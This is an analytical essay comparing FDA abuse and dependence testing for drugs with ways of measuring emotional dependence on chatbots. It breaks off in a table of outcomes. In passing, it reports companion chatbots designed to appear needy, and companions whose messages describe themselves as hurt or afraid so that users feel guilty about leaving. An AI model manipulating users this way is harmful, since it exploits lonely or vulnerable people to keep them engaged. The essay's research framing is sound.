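# Measuring the dependence liability of conversational AI before and after release

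## What dependence means for drugs and for chatbots

Dependence liability is a product's tendency to produce dependence in its users under stated conditions of use. The idea comes from pharmacology. Drug regulators have long asked companies to study psychoactive medicines for abuse and dependence before approval, and have watched for harm afterwards. Chatbots now raise a similar question because some of their users find it hard to stop. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, collected 334 Reddit entries by people who described addictive chatbot use. The Brighter Side's *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* describes one user who had physical stress and chest pain when away from the chatbot. Others wrote of anxiety when they tried to quit, constant thoughts about the chatbot, and strain on their work, studies and relationships.

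### The regulator's definitions

Chest pain on stopping sounds like drug withdrawal, but whether it is the same thing depends on how the terms are defined. The US Controlled Substances Act, which sorts drugs into five schedules of control, uses the terms "dependence" and "potential for abuse" but defines neither. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, therefore had to supply its own working definitions in *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017), a non-binding guidance document for drug companies.

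The FDA defines drug abuse as "the intentional, non-therapeutic use of a drug product or substance, even once," for a desired effect on mind or body. Abuse potential is the likelihood of such use with a particular product, and "abuse liability" means much the same. Physical dependence is a state in which the body has adapted to repeated use, so that "withdrawal signs and symptoms" appear when the person stops suddenly or takes a much smaller dose. The FDA does not define withdrawal separately. Psychological dependence is "impaired control over drug use", which the FDA attributes to the drug's rewarding properties or the distress a person feels without it. Tolerance is "a reduced response to a specific dose of drug after repeated administration", so that the person needs more to get the same effect.

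Abuse and dependence can each occur without the other. Someone who takes a stimulant once at a party has abused it, by this definition, without becoming dependent on it. The body can adapt to beta-blockers, which slow the heart, over months of use, and stopping abruptly can then cause symptoms, yet these drugs are not associated with abuse. The FDA puts antidepressants and some blood-pressure drugs in the same group. Physical dependence and tolerance therefore do not determine whether a drug has abuse potential, although they may add to it if the drug is already rewarding.

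Chatbots fit these definitions unevenly. Abuse fits worst because it means the non-therapeutic use of something that has a therapeutic use. Companion apps are sold for company and pleasure, so a person who opens one to feel better is using it as intended. Physical dependence requires physiological adaptation, which Reddit posts can't establish, and anxiety alone can cause chest pain. Tolerance is harder to judge. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) argue that ChatGPT use can show it, but sessions may also grow longer because the user has found more to do with the tool. To demonstrate tolerance, researchers would have to hold the session fixed and show that it gives less comfort in the eighth week than in the first.

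The definition of psychological dependence needs the least change to apply to chatbots. A person has impaired control over their use of a chatbot, either because using it is rewarding or because being without it hurts. Being without the chatbot plausibly hurt the user with chest pain, but a single post isn't enough to tell whether that user also had impaired control.

Under this scheme, liability belongs to a product and to the way people use it. The Controlled Substances Act ranks drugs, and placing a drug in a schedule doesn't require diagnosing a patient. The FDA also ties its assessments to conditions of use. A drug that is already controlled may need a modified assessment when a company proposes a new strength, dosage form, route of administration, patient population or medical purpose for it.

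Chatbots have their own equivalents of a drug's strength and route. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes products that unlock new abilities for frequent users, and others programmed to appear needy and reliant on a daily visit. The topic of conversation matters too. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked for five minutes a day to versions of ChatGPT built on GPT-4o. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics. A shift in stated preference is a long way from dependence, but its size varied with the topic even though the underlying model was the same.

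### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

Emotional dependence is a pattern in which a person needs a chatbot for comfort or company, finds it hard to cut down, and suffers distress or loss in other parts of life. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's company every evening but can stop at will and suffers no such harm does not meet the definition. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review from September 2026, describes a similar pattern of excessive emotional reliance that may involve compulsive behaviour and displace other sources of support. It adds that the evidence on companion chatbots does not establish this pattern as a clinical disorder.

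Heavy use is the easiest thing to mistake for emotional dependence, because a company can measure how long someone uses a chatbot but not how much they need it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who spend the same number of minutes with a chatbot can be casually enjoying it, getting a little extra reassurance, or relying on it as a central way to manage distress. Minutes of use are therefore at best a surrogate endpoint, a convenient measure used in place of the outcome that matters.

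Attachment is a separate concept. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) summarises four features of attachment in the classic theory. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them as a safe haven in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feels distress on separation. Children have such bonds with their parents, and nobody regards that as an illness. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes that the problem is an inability to adapt when the particular relationship changes, resulting in lasting distress or interference in daily life. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome.

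The same editorial suggests a rough way to recognise practical reliance. A programmer who cannot meet a deadline without an AI model relies on what the model can do, and would probably accept another model of equal ability. A person with an emotional bond may not feel that a technically comparable assistant is the same companion. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questionnaires built on craving, tolerance and withdrawal may mix emotional with functional dependence.

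Finally, delusion is a matter of belief. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) suggests that intensive use may reinforce distorted beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Dependence requires neither distorted beliefs nor psychotic symptoms. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Reddit post by a user of Replika, a companion app, who began by acknowledging that the companion was "an AI, a program, a machine". The user had gone a day without talking to it and was troubled by the thought of what would become of it if the conversations ever ended. The user wavered on whether the companion might be sentient, but still worried about it while knowing that it was a program.

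The distinction between liking and wanting applies across all of these. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. At first they usually occur together, but they can separate with repeated exposure, as in a smoker who gets little enjoyment from the tenth cigarette of the day and still goes out in the rain to buy more. The FDA's phrase for rewarding properties, the ability to produce "positive sensations that increase the likelihood of drug use", combines liking (the sensations) with wanting (the increased likelihood of use). A rating of how pleasant a chatbot conversation was measures liking, and it could stay flat or fall while a user returns more and more often. Knox and colleagues make a related point about a person who desires a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. A designer who serves only the desire for a cigarette works against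 the desire to stop.

### Where the drug analogy holds and where it fails

People behave in similar ways with drugs and chatbots. They can repeat the experience at will and can come to rely on it when they feel bad, and some lose control of their use, though many do not. Drugs and chatbots differ mostly in what a tester can measure.

The FDA first asks whether a new drug acts within the central nervous system, because drugs with abuse potential almost always do. Chemists can largely answer this from the drug's structure, its binding to receptors and its passage into the brain. A chatbot has no molecule to examine, and no comparable question identifies which chatbots need testing. Testing only companion apps would miss a great deal, because people also use general-purpose assistants for emotional support. Shi and colleagues argue that this use often begins by accident, when someone asks for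 help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. By the companies' own figures, about 3% of all interactions with general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support.

A chatbot also has no plasma level (the concentration of a drug in the blood) or half-life (the time that concentration takes to fall by half). Pharmacologists use these numbers to estimate how much of a drug has reached a person and when withdrawal should start. Researchers who study chatbots can measure exposure by the intensity of a given behaviour and the number and length of a person's sessions. But they can't use those measurements to predict whether any distress would begin on the first evening without the chatbot or in the third week.

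A chatbot with memory also adapts to what each user has told it, whereas every tablet in a batch contains the same thing. Two people who chat for an hour a day therefore receive different products. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that a chatbot's memory of a user's history and disclosures deepens emotional dependence. If so, the dose rises with continued use, without anyone deciding to raise it, even when the user spends the same amount of time chatting.

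Companies also change the product. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update alters their companion's personality. A test result for one version of a chatbot may therefore not hold for the next.

Withdrawal is also harder to identify with chatbots than with a drug such as a beta-blocker, because users may grieve for a chatbot they lose. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reacted with grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens to withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* allows for addiction-like symptoms too, but treats distress after the sudden loss of a digital support as something one might expect, and perhaps as a consumer protection issue. Because the distress would look much the same in either case, researchers would need to find out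 more, for instance whether the person craves the chatbot or misses a particular companion.

The FDA expects companies to test, among other things, whether animals will work to obtain a drug that acts on the brain. These tests give an early warning before many people have taken the drug. There is no equivalent test for chatbots because animals cannot follow a conversation, so researchers have to begin with software or people.

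People can also keep using a chatbot because they feel a duty to it, which doesn't happen with drugs. Knox and colleagues describe relationships with no natural endpoint, in which users feel guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion, sometimes after the companion's messages have described it as hurt or afraid. The FDA's definition of psychological dependence covers reward and distress but not a sense of duty, and a questionnaire copied from drug research would probably miss it.

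### The dispute over "chatbot addiction"

Some psychiatrists think chatbot dependence resembles drug dependence closely enough to describe it in the same terms. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), part of a series by the psychiatrist Allen Frances, argues that drugs and chatbots produce a similar pattern of dependence but differ in which consequences are most troubling. Many people take drugs recreationally without becoming addicted, while others use them compulsively. The commentary argues that the same is true of chatbots, with the young and the vulnerable at greatest risk. It compares free chatbots to a dealer's free samples and interprets users' fury at a less habit-forming version of ChatGPT as withdrawal.

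Much of this is assertion. People also get angry when email programs are redesigned, so anger at an update is weak evidence of withdrawal. Chatbots had been widely available for only three years, which is too short a time to support the claim that dependence on them is "probably lifelong." The commentary is far more careful about diagnosis, where it cites the same short record to argue that it is much too early to add chatbot addiction to the DSM or the ICD, the two manuals psychiatrists use to classify mental disorders.

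The comparison with drugs does not fail merely because chatbots involve no substance. Psychiatrists already recognise gambling disorder as an addiction, and Treuer and Incze propose to understand chatbot use within the same kind of behavioural framework. A harder objection is that the evidence for chatbot addiction may be too weak. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, questioned whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound construct. Dolan describes a 2026 critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team compared what earlier studies had measured with strict psychological definitions, and concluded that the studies fall short of showing either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. By their standard, relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically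 a disorder. Problematic use involves losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or carrying on despite conflict and harm.

That verdict rests on 12 original studies, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints, from a literature that spans 2010 to 2025 and covers physical robots and scripted chatbots as well as modern language models. The logs of the first database search were lost, so the reviewers went back to verify each source and do not present the set as exhaustive. One study surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot, but neither figure measures loss of control. Another combined app reviews with an open-ended survey of 66 users. Studies of this kind would have had trouble detecting an addiction even if it existed, so the review is better evidence about the state of the field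 than about the users.

Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reached a compatible judgement from a different set of papers. Yan graded 16 of the 22 empirical records as lower-leverage evidence and 6 as moderate.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School holds a view of attachment that competes with the review's. According to Harvard D3's description of his work, he calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they answer back, are available instantly and carry little risk of rejection. He distinguishes secure from dysfunctional attachment and does not regard attachment as harmful in itself. His argument is based on what the products offer, while the review's is based on what studies have shown in users. Both could be right. Studies that tested the same users for all four functions of attachment, including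 separation distress, would help settle the question.

Shen and colleagues draw on users' own accounts to defend the word "addiction" against its critics. They sort the accounts into escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". The accounts contain evidence that meets the review's criteria, including failed attempts to stop and damage to work and relationships. But they come from people who already call themselves addicted, and they cannot show how common the problem is or whether the chatbot caused it.

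### Measurement without a diagnosis

Researchers can measure dependence liability without resolving any of this. A doctor can plan a gradual end to a course of beta-blockers without deciding that the patient is an addict, because the plan depends on what happens when the drug stops. Likewise, if more users fail to cut down on one version of a chatbot than on another, with similar groups and under the same conditions, the first version has the greater liability in that respect, whatever psychiatrists eventually call the users' condition. This comparison suits Knox and colleagues' definition of harm, under which a chatbot harms people if they end up worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one.

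In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) measured emotional dependence on AI in 666 adults in China. They made no diagnoses and described the outcome as non-clinical. It had six indicators: impaired control, distress, continued use, the feeling that the AI understands the user, reliance on it to regulate emotion, and displacement of offline communication. Feeling understood is hardly harmful in itself, but it counts toward the same total as the other indicators. A total could therefore rise because people felt understood or because they had stopped seeing their friends. Reporting each indicator separately would avoid this problem.

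Without a diagnosis, there is no fixed line between a case and a non-case. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review from July 2026, found that some researchers apply the DSM's criteria for behavioural addictions to generative AI, while others adapt definitions from gaming, social media or general internet use. The percentages of "addicted" users in these studies are therefore not comparable. A study can still compare two chatbots if its investigators choose the indicators and the cut-off before they see the data.

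## How a drug is tested for abuse and dependence before approval

A company that tests a new drug for abuse potential has to choose its measures and cut-offs before it sees any data. The FDA also expects the company to test the drug first in the laboratory, then in animals, then in people, and to use the results of each stage to decide what to test in the next.

The procedure grew out of a search for painkillers that would not cause dependence. *Testing for Abuse Liability of Drugs in Humans* (Fischman and Mello, 1989) describes the work of the Committee on Problems of Drug Dependence, an American scientific body that dates from 1929 and set up a monkey colony at the University of Michigan in the late 1930s to test new compounds. The committee did not begin to consider a programme of tests in people until 1983. In the same volume Charles Schuster, then director of the US National Institute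 on Drug Abuse, argued that a drug with high abuse liability need not be kept off the market, and that the purpose of testing was to allow it to be sold with its risks known and suitable controls in place. Today a drug can still do badly on every abuse test and be approved, with a stricter schedule and a stronger label.

### The rules in force

A federal regulation requires the application for any drug with a potential for abuse to include an analysis of the relevant studies and a proposed controlled-substance schedule. The 2017 guidance explains how to do the studies, though a company can propose other methods if they satisfy the law.

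The guidance is still current. The FDA lists the January 2017 version as final, and the agency's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), a February list of documents its drug centre planned for the year, includes no revision of it. The agency added four topics in July, but abuse potential was not among them (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

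In July 2026 the FDA finalised separate guidance on psychedelics such as psilocybin, LSD and MDMA. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Clinical Trial Design for Psychedelic Drug Development* (2026), companies can usually skip some of the animal tests for these drugs and sometimes the human study. They must still assess abuse potential and propose a schedule.

European regulators and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ask for broadly similar animal studies. *A critical assessment of the abuse, dependence and associated safety risks*, a review of cannabinoids, notes that the FDA also gives great weight to a trial in experienced drug users.

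### Brain activity and animal studies

The first step is to determine whether the drug, or any major product of its breakdown in the body, acts in the brain. Chemists examine its structure and test whether it binds to many dozens of sites, including the dopamine, opioid and cannabinoid systems. Researchers have linked only some of these sites to abuse, but the FDA wants a broad screen because a drug with a new mechanism may have a previously unseen kind of abuse potential. Drugs that enter the brain rapidly also pose a higher risk of abuse, according to *Mind the gap! Addressing unresolved aspects of abuse potential evaluation and scheduling*, a 2025 review of psychedelics.

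If the drug is active in the brain, the company next tests it in animals, usually rats. In a self-administration study, a rat first learns to press a bar for food. The experimenters gradually increase the number of presses required for each reward from one to ten. They then replace the food with an intravenous dose of a known drug of abuse, and check that the rat stops pressing when the bar delivers only vehicle, the inactive liquid that carries the drug. Once the rat presses steadily for the known drug, the experimenters replace it with the new drug. If the rat works much harder for the new drug than for vehicle, people will probably find the drug rewarding too. Each dose is a fraction of the human equivalent, so that the rat can take repeated doses without overdosing or being satisfied after the first.

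A drug discrimination study tests whether the new drug feels like a known drug of abuse. A rat learns to press one bar after an injection of the known drug and another after an injection of the same solution without the drug. It must choose correctly more than 80% of the time before testing begins. Then it receives the new drug and gets ten presses. If more than 80% are on the bar for the known drug, the two drugs presumably feel alike. Less than 20% means they don't, and the agency treats 60% to 80% as a sign of some similarity. A third test, conditioned place preference, records whether the animal prefers the side of the cage where it received the drug. The agency considers this test less sensitive and less reliable than self-administration.

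All three studies include a positive control, a comparison product already known to produce the effect. If rats will not work to get a known drug of abuse, the experiment has failed, and their indifference to the new drug is not evidence that it has low abuse potential. Similarly, if a chatbot trial finds no sign of dependence but did not include a condition known to produce it, readers can't tell whether the chatbot was harmless or the trial was too short, too small or poor at measuring dependence.

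Animal tests can miss a drug's potential for abuse. Rats generally do not self-administer hallucinogens that act on a particular serotonin receptor, although people take them for pleasure, so the psychedelic guidance usually waives tests of self-administration and place preference. Rats also take cannabinoids only under limited conditions, although people use these for pleasure too. Drug discrimination tests depend on how the drug works, so a drug with a new mechanism may not resemble any drug the rat has learned to recognize. For such drugs, the FDA suggests testing no more often than every other day, because an animal that has developed tolerance may fail to respond to a drug that one without tolerance would seek out.

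The company usually runs these studies after the end of phase 2, the mid-sized trials that help establish the dose. Except in self-administration studies, researchers typically aim for blood levels in animals equal to those from the highest planned dose and levels at least two to three times as high, because recreational users often take several times the medical dose. If the planned dose later changes, the company may have to repeat the studies.

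### Warning signs in ordinary trials

Meanwhile, company staff search the adverse events in trials of the drug's safety and effectiveness for signs that someone might take it for its effects. Adverse events are unwanted outcomes that follow use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. The most important sign is euphoria. Others include hallucinations, feelings of detachment, overdoses and missing supplies of the drug.

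Sleepiness from a sleeping pill and better mood from an antidepressant are intended effects, so neither suggests abuse potential unless euphoria accompanies it. Healthy volunteers in early trials often report more events that could suggest abuse potential than patients do in later trials, perhaps because the volunteers receive larger doses or because illness changes how patients respond. The agency therefore wants the events broken down by dose and population.

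Under the FDA's psychedelic guidance, investigators should record euphoria and altered perception as adverse events, even when participants do not mind them and even when these effects may be part of the treatment, as King & Spalding's *FDA's New Psychedelic Drug Guidance Paves a Path to Approval* (2026) explains. The law firm sees this as a way to build evidence for strict scheduling. It also makes scientific sense, because researchers who recorded only complaints would miss the effects most likely to bring people back. A chatbot reporting system that collected only complaints would have the same gap.

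If the animal studies or the adverse events suggest abuse potential, the company will probably have to run a human abuse potential study. If neither does, the agency is unlikely to recommend one, though it expects the company to discuss the data before skipping the study.

### The human abuse potential study

The participants are recreational drug users, typically aged 18 to 55, who have recently used drugs of the same general type as the new one, such as sedatives if the new drug is a sedative. They know how such drugs feel and can tolerate large doses. The FDA advises against using people without drug experience, because nobody has validated their ratings as a guide to abuse potential. Investigators also exclude anyone who is dependent on a drug other than caffeine or nicotine, and anyone in treatment or recovery. If the study involves an opioid, they give each volunteer naloxone, which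 blocks opioids, and watch for signs of withdrawal for two hours.

Volunteers then go through a qualification phase. Each receives a placebo and the positive control on separate occasions, usually without knowing which is which, and rates them on a scale from 0 (strong disliking) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (strong liking). To qualify, a person must score the placebo between 40 and 60, and the control above 60 and at least 15 points higher than the placebo. *Navigating the Unchartered Territory of Assessing Psychedelics* (Setnik, Martynowicz and colleagues, 2025) gives a peak score of at least 65 for the control as a typical criterion. Someone who scored the placebo at 48 and the control at 66 would qualify, but someone who scored them at 58 and 70 would not, because the scores are only 12 points apart.

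This filter removes people who can't tell a drug from a placebo. It also slightly biases the later comparison between the new drug and the control, because participants were selected for liking the control drug but not for liking the new one. A new drug could look less attractive than the control partly for that reason. The comparison with placebo doesn't have this problem.

In the treatment phase, each participant takes every treatment once, in random order. There are at least five treatments: placebo, one or two doses of the positive control, and three or more doses of the new drug. The doses of the new drug include the highest dose planned for patients and, if it is safe, a dose two to three times as large. Neither the participants nor the staff know which treatment is which. If the products look different, participants take a real version of one together with a dummy version of the other.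 The investigators balance the order of treatments across participants so that no drug has the advantage of always following a weak one.

Between sessions, the investigators wait for the drug to clear, typically for five half-lives of the longest-lasting drug in the study, which leaves about 3% of it. This crossover design is efficient because it compares each person's ratings with their own, which accounts for some people rating everything highly. But it depends on the first treatment wearing off before the next begins. Waiting a few days can't undo the effects of a week spent confiding in a chatbot companion, so the design would be much harder to justify for chatbot studies.

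After an oral dose, participants typically rate the drug every half hour for the first few hours, then less often up to 24 hours. The main outcome, or primary endpoint, is peak Drug Liking, the highest score a person gives on the "at this moment" scale. Because the peak is the highest of many ratings, small random changes can push it slightly above 50 even for a placebo.

"Take Drug Again" and "Overall Drug Liking" are secondary endpoints. Participants answer these questions after the peak has passed, often the next day, when they can weigh the drug's pleasant effects against any unpleasant ones that followed. Willingness to take the drug again is closer to wanting than a momentary rating of pleasure is, though it is still a stated intention after a single dose. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, crossover study to evaluate the human abuse liability of solriamfetol* also measured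 how much money each dose was worth to participants. About a day after each dose, they made a series of hypothetical choices between having the treatment again and receiving a sum of money, which could give the dose a value from $0.26 to $47.97.

Setnik and colleagues propose making "Take Drug Again" the primary endpoint for psychedelics, because a frightening hour can lower the liking score of a drug that people still choose to take again. Blinding also fails with psychedelics, because participants who see the walls moving know they did not take a placebo. The working group suggested adding a low dose of the psychedelic, or another drug with similar effects, to make guessing harder. In May 2025 it reported that no psychedelic had gone through a formal study of this kind for approval, so these proposals were untested.

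The main analysis covers only people who completed the study, meaning those who gave at least one liking score within two hours of the drug's peak blood level in every session. This leaves out anyone a treatment made too sleepy or sick to answer. The FDA still expects investigators to examine safety data from everyone who started.

### The three tests and their margins

Let C, P and T stand for the average peak liking scores of the positive control, the placebo and the new drug under test. The company has to test three hypotheses:

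1. Control against placebo. The starting assumption is C − P ≤ δ₁, and the company must show that C − P > δ₁, where δ₁ is greater than zero. This establishes that the study could detect a drug that people like.
2. Control against test drug. The starting assumption is C − T ≤ δ₂, and the company must show that C − T > δ₂, where δ₂ is zero or more. This establishes that people like the new drug less than the known drug of abuse.
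3. Test drug against placebo. The starting assumption is T − P ≥ δ₃, and the company must show that T − P < δ₃, where δ₃ is greater than zero. This establishes that the new drug is close enough to placebo.

Each δ is a margin, measured in points on the liking scale. The FDA sets no values, because suitable margins vary with the measure, the class of drug and the way people take it. The company has to choose the margins and justify them in its protocol. Otherwise it could see that its drug scored nine points above placebo and then decide that ten points was a reasonable margin.

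The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the new drug is about as attractive as the control and differs from placebo. The agency makes the company gather enough evidence to reject this assumption. If the study instead assumed that the drug was harmless, a weak study would help the company, because small and noisy studies often fail to find differences. Efficacy trials avoid the same problem by assuming that the drug does not work, so a weak study hurts the company.

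In an invented example, a company gives a new sedative to 40 experienced users. The average peak liking scores are 52 for placebo, 84 for the positive control, and 54, 56 and 66 for the low, middle and high doses of the new drug. The company set its margins in advance at 15, 0 and 11 points. For simplicity, assume that every difference is uncertain by 5 points at the one-sided 5% level that the guidance recommends.

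| Invented comparison | Difference | After allowing for uncertainty | Company must show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control − placebo | 32 | at least 27 | more than 15 | pass |
| Control − low dose | 30 | at least 25 | more than 0 | pass |
| Control − middle dose | 28 | at least 23 | more than 0 | pass |
| Control − high dose | 18 | at least 13 | more than 0 | pass |
| Low dose − placebo | 2 | at most 7 | less than 11 | pass |
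| Middle dose − placebo | 4 | at most 9 | less than 11 | pass |
| High dose − placebo | 14 | at most 19 | less than 11 | fail |

The study worked, and people liked the new sedative less than the control at every dose, but the company can't show that the high dose resembles placebo. Under the guidance, a drug must succeed at every dose, so the company has not demonstrated an absence of abuse potential. The guidance also recommends no statistical correction for making so many comparisons, because when all of them must succeed, extra comparisons give the company more ways to fail and don't raise its chance of succeeding by luck.

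If the company had recruited only ten people, a quarter as many, and got the same averages, the uncertainty would roughly double, to 10 points. The middle dose could then be as much as 14 points above placebo, so it would fail too. Under the efficacy convention, the same small study would have found "no significant difference" between the middle dose and placebo, and a careless reader might have called the drug safe. Chatbot studies often report results this way. A trial that finds no significant rise in emotional dependence has not shown that there was none, unless its investigators set a margin beforehand and the data rule out anything larger.

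*The novel uncompetitive NMDA receptor antagonist esmethadone (REL-1017) has no meaningful abuse potential in recreational drug users* used the opioid oxycodone as its positive control. For the study to be valid, oxycodone had to score more than 15 points above placebo, and it passed with a median difference of 35 points. Each dose of esmethadone scored at least 19 points below oxycodone, when the test required only a difference greater than zero. The median difference between esmethadone and placebo was zero at 25 mg and 75 mg, and 7 points at 150 mg, which is six times the planned dose. All three doses passed the test of similarity to placebo, though the evidence was weaker for the highest dose (p = 0.036).

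Another study shows why the third test needs a margin. In *Abuse Potential and Pharmacodynamic Characteristics of Oral and Intranasal Eluxadoline*, oral oxycodone reached average peaks of 85.8 and 90.9 at its two doses, 30 to 35 points above placebo. Eluxadoline, a drug that acts on opioid receptors, reached 56.8, 58.7 and 60.0 as the dose rose from 100 mg to 1,000 mg. The two higher doses differed significantly from placebo, but only by a few points. Because a real difference can be too small to matter, the company has to set the margin in advance to define how small that is.

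### Physical dependence and the discontinuation protocol

A human abuse potential study can't measure dependence because it gives single doses, spaced far apart, to people chosen for not being dependent. The company has to assess physical dependence separately, by stopping the drug after repeated use.

Researchers usually test for dependence in animals first, too. They give the animals the drug for at least four weeks, at doses that produce blood levels matching those in humans, and then stop it abruptly. They record behaviour from several days before the drug is stopped, to establish a baseline, and continue daily for at least a week afterwards or until the drug has left the body. A positive control has to produce more withdrawal than the vehicle.

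The company normally tests for dependence in people by adding a monitored discontinuation period to the end of a phase 2 or phase 3 efficacy trial, when patients have already taken the drug for some time, rather than in a dedicated trial. The FDA generally prefers an abrupt stop to a gradual one, because that is how many patients stop. Investigators then watch participants for at least five half-lives of the drug, so a drug with a half-life of four days would need at least twenty days of observation. Participants may keep a daily diary and rate their mood and symptoms, while investigators compare adverse events before and after the stop. Blood samples can show whether symptoms appear as the drug level falls.

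Withdrawal can be hard to tell from the return of the illness. A patient who becomes anxious after stopping an anxiety drug may be in withdrawal, or may have the old anxiety back. The agency therefore suggests using a scale for the original disease alongside one for withdrawal from that class of drug. The type of symptom can also help, since withdrawal often reverses a drug's effects. Opioids cause constipation, for example, and stopping them can cause diarrhoea. Similarly, a lonely person who loses a companion app may feel lonely again without being in withdrawal. A study could separate the two only if it had measured loneliness before the person started using the app.

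Stopping a drug abruptly is sometimes too dangerous for patients. People with epilepsy, for example, might have seizures. The company may then run a separate study in healthy volunteers, or rely on animal studies if even healthy people would be at serious risk. Whether a drug needs to be tested for physical dependence at all also depends on how it is used. The FDA's *Psychedelic Drugs* (2023), the draft that preceded the July 2026 guidance, distinguished occasional doses from prolonged continuous use when it discussed whether to do this testing.

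The results go into the drug's label. Federal rules require the label to describe psychological as well as physical dependence, the amount of drug over time that may lead to tolerance or dependence, and the effects of stopping abruptly. The 2017 guidance describes no separate human trial of psychological dependence. It covers the drug's immediate rewards, the symptoms that follow when it stops, and the signs of substance use disorder that companies should look for in their clinical trials. None of these studies is designed to follow people for weeks and measure whether they are losing control of their use. Chatbot researchers are mostly concerned with psychological dependence, so they can borrow less of the drug procedure than they might expect from its length.

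### How well laboratory results predict abuse

Peak liking is a good measure of whether people can feel and enjoy a drug. Shram, Levy-Cooperman and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Optimal Measures of Human Abuse Potential*, reanalysed 19 studies with 570 recreational users, comparing known drugs of abuse with placebo. Peak Drug Liking differed between the drugs and placebo by more than one standard deviation, a large effect. Averaging a person's liking over the whole session gave noisier results and smaller differences. The many rating scales in these studies also seem largely to measure the same thing, since in a further analysis of nine studies a single factor of positive effects and euphoria accounted for 77% of the variance, while negative effects accounted for 17.9%.

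Predicting what happens outside the laboratory is harder. Shram and colleagues compared the size of each drug's effect on peak liking with reports of abuse-related adverse events after the drug reached the market, and found a correlation of 0.52. Liking scores were therefore useful, but they accounted for only about 27% of the variation in reports.

The correlation of 0.52 might understate the link between liking and abuse. The analysis used drugs that served as active controls, which investigators choose because people like them, and correlations tend to shrink when all the scores are high. The reports are also a poor measure of abuse, since they depend on how many people take a drug and who files a report. But 19 studies can include only a limited number of different control drugs, so the estimate is probably imprecise, and the true correlation could be higher or lower. It would be wrong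 to treat 0.52 as a fixed value or to assume that liking scores for chatbots would be as predictive.

Animal results have similar limits. *The evaluation of the abuse liability of drugs* describes self-administration as the procedure researchers generally consider most valid, but notes that even this rarely predicts how much people will abuse a specific drug. *Physical dependence in animals* had warned in 1977 against relying on any single method, because the best predictors may differ between drug classes. The FDA's sequence follows that advice by combining chemistry, animal behaviour, adverse events and human ratings.

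Even a good combination of tests can miss how widely people will misuse a drug. Oxycodone scores so high on liking that companies use it as a positive control, but regulators could not have predicted from a liking score how many people would misuse a particular long-acting version. King & Spalding cite the removal of the original extended-release form as a decision based on misuse across the population. How much a drug is abused depends on prescribing, price, supply and who gets it, and a session in a research clinic holds all of these fixed.

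### Why post-marketing data are not a substitute

When a substance is already on sale somewhere, the FDA wants data on its real-world abuse, which companies can draw from national surveys, poison centres, reporting databases and online forums. But the FDA states in its guidance that these sources "are not a substitute for a thorough abuse potential assessment" before a company applies for approval.

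Every source of data on abuse has limitations. A hundred reports of abuse suggest a more common problem if a drug has a thousand users than if it has ten million, so the agency asks companies to compare the figures with prescription volume and, where possible, with figures for comparable drugs. A new molecule has no such record, and waiting for one would mean testing the drug on its first patients without a placebo group or a planned observation period.

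Before a drug with abuse potential goes on sale, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration weigh eight factors, including its abuse potential, risk to public health and dependence liability. The health department then recommends a schedule to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which makes the final decision. Under a 2015 law, approval of a new drug that needs scheduling can't take effect until the DEA issues a rule scheduling it. The label must state the schedule and carry warnings about dependence. Officials therefore need evidence of these risks before they can observe customers using the drug.

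Psychedelics are the closest thing to an exception, because people had used many of them for decades before companies sought approval. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the July 2026 guidance accepts that a human abuse potential study may be unnecessary when extensive clinical studies have already characterised the relevant effects and robust epidemiological data exist. Chatbots also reached the public first, but long public use alone does not meet these conditions. Most chatbot studies so far are surveys or collections of users' own accounts, which provide much less evidence than the agency asks for.

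## Which outcomes to measure in chatbot users

The standard human study of a new drug has one main outcome, peak liking, and investigators agree on how to measure it. Chatbot researchers have no agreed equivalent. Some report minutes of use, while others report questionnaire totals or changes in loneliness. A chatbot could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The table sets seven candidates beside their nearest counterparts in drug testing. The schedules are suggestions, not an established standard.

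| Outcome | Nearest drug measure | When to measure it | Possible false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Peak Drug Liking | After every conversation, for several weeks | Novelty or an enjoyable topic |
| Wanting | "Take Drug Again" and choices between a dose and money | Weekly | Notifications, or a work project that needs the chatbot |
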